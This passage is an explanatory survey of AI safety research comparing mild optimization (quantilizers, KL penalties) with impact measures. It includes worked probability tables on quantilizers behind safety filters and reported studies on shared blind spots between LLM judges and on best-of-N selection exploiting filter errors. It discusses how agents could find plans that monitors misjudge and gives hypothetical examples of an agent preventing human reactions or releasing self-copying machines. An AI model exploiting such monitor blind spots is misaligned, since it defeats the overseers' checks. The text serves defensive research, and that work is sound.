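Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, prefers mild optimization to impact measures as a backup for other safety methods. Mild optimization means not pushing the score as high as possible, as in quantilizing. An impact measure still lets the agent optimize hard against a metric that isn't quite right, so the agent may find harmful plans that the measure misses. A slightly wrong penalty could even make the agent's goal worse. Supporters of this view sometimes say that mild optimization addresses the cause of proxy failures, while impact penalties treat one particularly bad symptom. Demski concedes that a mild optimizer might negligently cause a catastrophe that a low-impact agent would work hard to avoid, but he considers negligence the easier problem to solve.

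*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also argues for limiting optimization, on the grounds that nobody can tell in advance at what point more of it becomes harmful. This uncertainty is a good reason to be cautious, but it also means that a designer can't be sure a chosen q or KL penalty stays short of that point. *Embedded Agency* describes the risk level of a quantilizer as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

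Critics reply that mild optimization weakens the bias towards proxy errors without removing it. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows this for KL penalties. If two outputs are equally likely under the base distribution, their proxy scores alone determine which one the optimized model is more likely to produce. When the worse output scores one point higher, a penalty weight of 1 makes it 2.7 times as likely as the better one. A weight of 10 reduces this to 1.1 times, but no finite weight makes the better output more likely than the worse one.

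The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on the kind of limit. If proxy scores have no ceiling, a quantilizer still limits how much more likely an error can become, while a KL penalty doesn't. Raising the risk of a disaster from one in a billion to one in ten million might be acceptable even though the bias remains, but raising it from 1% to 100% isn't.

Other researchers doubt that anyone can define impact without first working out what people value. In the forum discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Daniel Filan argues that actions have chaotic effects, which could even change which children people have. To ignore most of these changes, a measure would need to represent the world much as people do when they judge it. Filan suspects that this would take about as much human input as teaching the AI people's values directly, which would make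 the impact measure unnecessary. He calls this an impression, not a firm belief.

In the same discussion, Vaniver makes the related point that dividing alignment into two problems helps only if we can solve one without the other, and he doubts that impact can be separated in this way. Wei Dai thinks that negative side effects are too complex to capture, and that attainable utility preservation aims only to prevent catastrophic ones. An AI that avoided only catastrophic side effects would be unsuitable for ordinary work such as inventing a better widget, because it might still do a lot of lesser damage. Another participant quotes Rohin Shah, who says that an impact measure can hardly be safe, useful and independent of human values all at once.

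Krakovna shares some of these concerns but thinks critics are wrong to require that an impact measure be free of human values. In her view, it only has to be easier to design than a complete account of those values. She suggests choosing auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about, or inferring preferences from how people have already arranged the world. On the podcast AXRP (2021), she called the research "minimalistic value alignment", since a general rule against large effects may be easier to specify than everything people want.

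The entry on *low impact* includes a similar exchange. One side argues that a good enough learner could predict which consequences people would object to, so it wouldn't need a separate concept of impact. The other replies that the first highly capable systems may not learn reliably enough to do that. If impact has a simple core, engineers could build it in with methods they already understand.

Krakovna's standard seems more reasonable. Calibrated Collective Oversight already works without a value-free definition of impact, because its overseers are language models that can identify much of what people object to. This supports her claim that a usable penalty doesn't require a full account of human values. But it doesn't answer Demski's objection, since a capable agent could still search for plans that its overseers misjudge.

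### The argument for using both

Arbital argues for combining the limits by considering an agent that has an impact penalty but optimizes as hard as it can. After painting a car pink, this agent keeps trying to bring its remaining impact closer to zero. It might go to great lengths to stop anyone from reacting to the car, because their reactions would count as changes to the world. The harder it tries, the more likely it is to find a strange plan that exploits a small flaw in the impact measure. A milder agent would settle for a fairly low impact, so it would be less likely to find such a plan.

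Mild optimization alone isn't enough either, because a harmful plan can be easy to find. An agent that puts very little effort into planning might still turn galaxies into pink cars, for example by releasing a simple self-copying machine that paints whatever it reaches. An impact penalty should count heavily against that plan, even if it is among the first the agent considers. Arbital also recommends giving the agent a small goal that it can clearly achieve. The general principle, which comes from computer security, is that engineers should try to make each part safe on its own and then design the rest of the system as if that part had a flaw.

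Combining the two limits could also help with successors, because an attainable-utility penalty could discourage a quantilizer from plans that gain unusual amounts of power. But the protection would be incomplete, because a second agent can get around such a penalty too.

### A quantilizer behind a filter

In the version of the ten-thousand-plan example where 100 disastrous plans all score higher than any harmless one, a 1% quantilizer keeps exactly those 100 plans, so it always causes a disaster. A maximizer behind a filter that misses 1% of disasters causes one about 63% of the time.

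Now suppose the filter removes the plans it flags as unsafe, and the quantilizer then picks at random from the top 1% of the rest. On average, one disastrous plan gets past the filter along with the 9,900 harmless ones. The quantilizer therefore chooses among about 99 plans, one of which is disastrous, so the chance of disaster is about 1%.

| Selection rule | No filter | Filter that misses 1% of disasters |
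|---|---|---|
| Random plan | 1% | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer with q = 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer with q = 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Maximizer | 100% | 63% |

The filter makes disasters rare among the remaining plans, and the quantilizer limits how much the proxy can favour those that get through. If p is the share of disasters in the base distribution, m the share of them that the filter misses and s the share of all plans that it passes, then

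$$\text{chance of disaster}\leq\frac{p\,m}{s\,q}.$$

The order of the two steps affects how useful the system is. If the quantilizer chooses first and the filter then checks its choice, the risk is still 1%, but in the other 99% of cases the filter blocks the plan and the system does nothing. Letting the quantilizer retry until a plan passes would be dangerous, because all its candidates are disasters. If the filter had missed even one, the quantilizer would eventually choose it, so the risk would return to 63%.

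The 1% figure depends on the assumptions that the proxy's errors are independent of the filter's, that the filter blocks no harmless plans, and that disasters are rare in the base distribution. In the table, one assumption changes at a time, with q at 1% and the filter applied first.

| Change | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The filter blocks half of the harmless plans | 2% |
| The filter blocks 90% of the harmless plans | 10% |
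| 30% of the base distribution is disastrous | 43% |
| The filter misses half of the disasters that fool the proxy | 50% |

False blocks raise the risk because they leave the quantilizer fewer harmless plans to choose from. If the filter blocked 99% of the harmless plans, the top 1% would contain about one plan, and the quantilizer would behave like a maximizer. If 30% of the base distribution is disastrous, about 30 disasters get past the filter, and all of them are among the roughly 70 plans the quantilizer chooses from. The calculation also assumes that the system can't predict what the filter will miss, but a network that searches internally might be able to.

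In the last row, whatever makes the proxy score a disaster highly also makes the filter classify it as safe. The filter could miss only 1% of dangerous plans in ordinary testing and still miss half of these disasters. If all 100 disasters instead share one possible blind spot, the average risk stays at about 1%, as it does for a maximizer.

### Evidence on shared errors and filtered selection

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks miss the same dangerous action, using 560 agent actions that a check should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, so each judge missed about half of what the other missed. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the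 1.4% expected from independent errors.

Yang didn't test proxies, but many proxies are language-model judges too, so the 50% in the last row of the table is plausible. The results also suggest pairing a learned proxy with a filter that works differently, such as fixed permissions. However, nobody in the study adapted their actions to get past the checks, and the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set from fields the rules weren't written for.

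Shared errors matter even more with many layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safety techniques which each fail 10% of the time fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. *SAGE* (2026) gives the general rule that extra layers can't guarantee a joint failure rate below the probability of a cause that defeats every layer. A quantilizer's factor of 1/q doesn't depend on recognizing harm, so a filter's blind spot doesn't weaken it. But if one language model supplies both the base distribution and the filter, a single flaw could make harmful plans common and also keep the filter from catching them.

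The danger of selecting hard behind a filter comes from picking the answer with the highest proxy score. Filtering alone doesn't create it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proves that sampling from a language model and skipping tokens whose expected safety is too low can't lower the average safety of the answers.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto studied that case in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026). In a toy simulation, 1% of candidates were unsafe but passed the filter, and their proxy scores varied much more than those of safe candidates. The share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

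They also proved that limiting the chi-squared divergence from the filtered base distribution limits this increase, however many candidates the program draws. If κ is the share of unsafe outputs among those that pass the filter, the final share can differ from κ by at most

$$\sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

In the combined example, κ is about 0.01%. A 1% quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of at most 99, so this bound allows a risk of about 10%. The quantilizer's limit on the density ratio gives a tighter bound of 1%.

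The effect was smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. One model filtered the answers, a reward model chose among those that passed, and a separate classifier judged whether the chosen answer was safe. When the reward model was Beaver, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. When it was Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%.

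Skywork tended to rank safe answers above the unsafe ones that had passed the filter, so selecting harder made the system safer. A softer selection rule that limits the chi-squared divergence did worse with Skywork, with 8.7% of answers unsafe. A process limit therefore makes the system less safe when the proxy is good at avoiding harm, and a designer who adds one accepts this in exchange for protection in case the proxy isn't. The experiment covered only separate draws, and Wachi and colleagues suggest that agents that revise their plans in response to scores may exploit a filter's errors more strongly.
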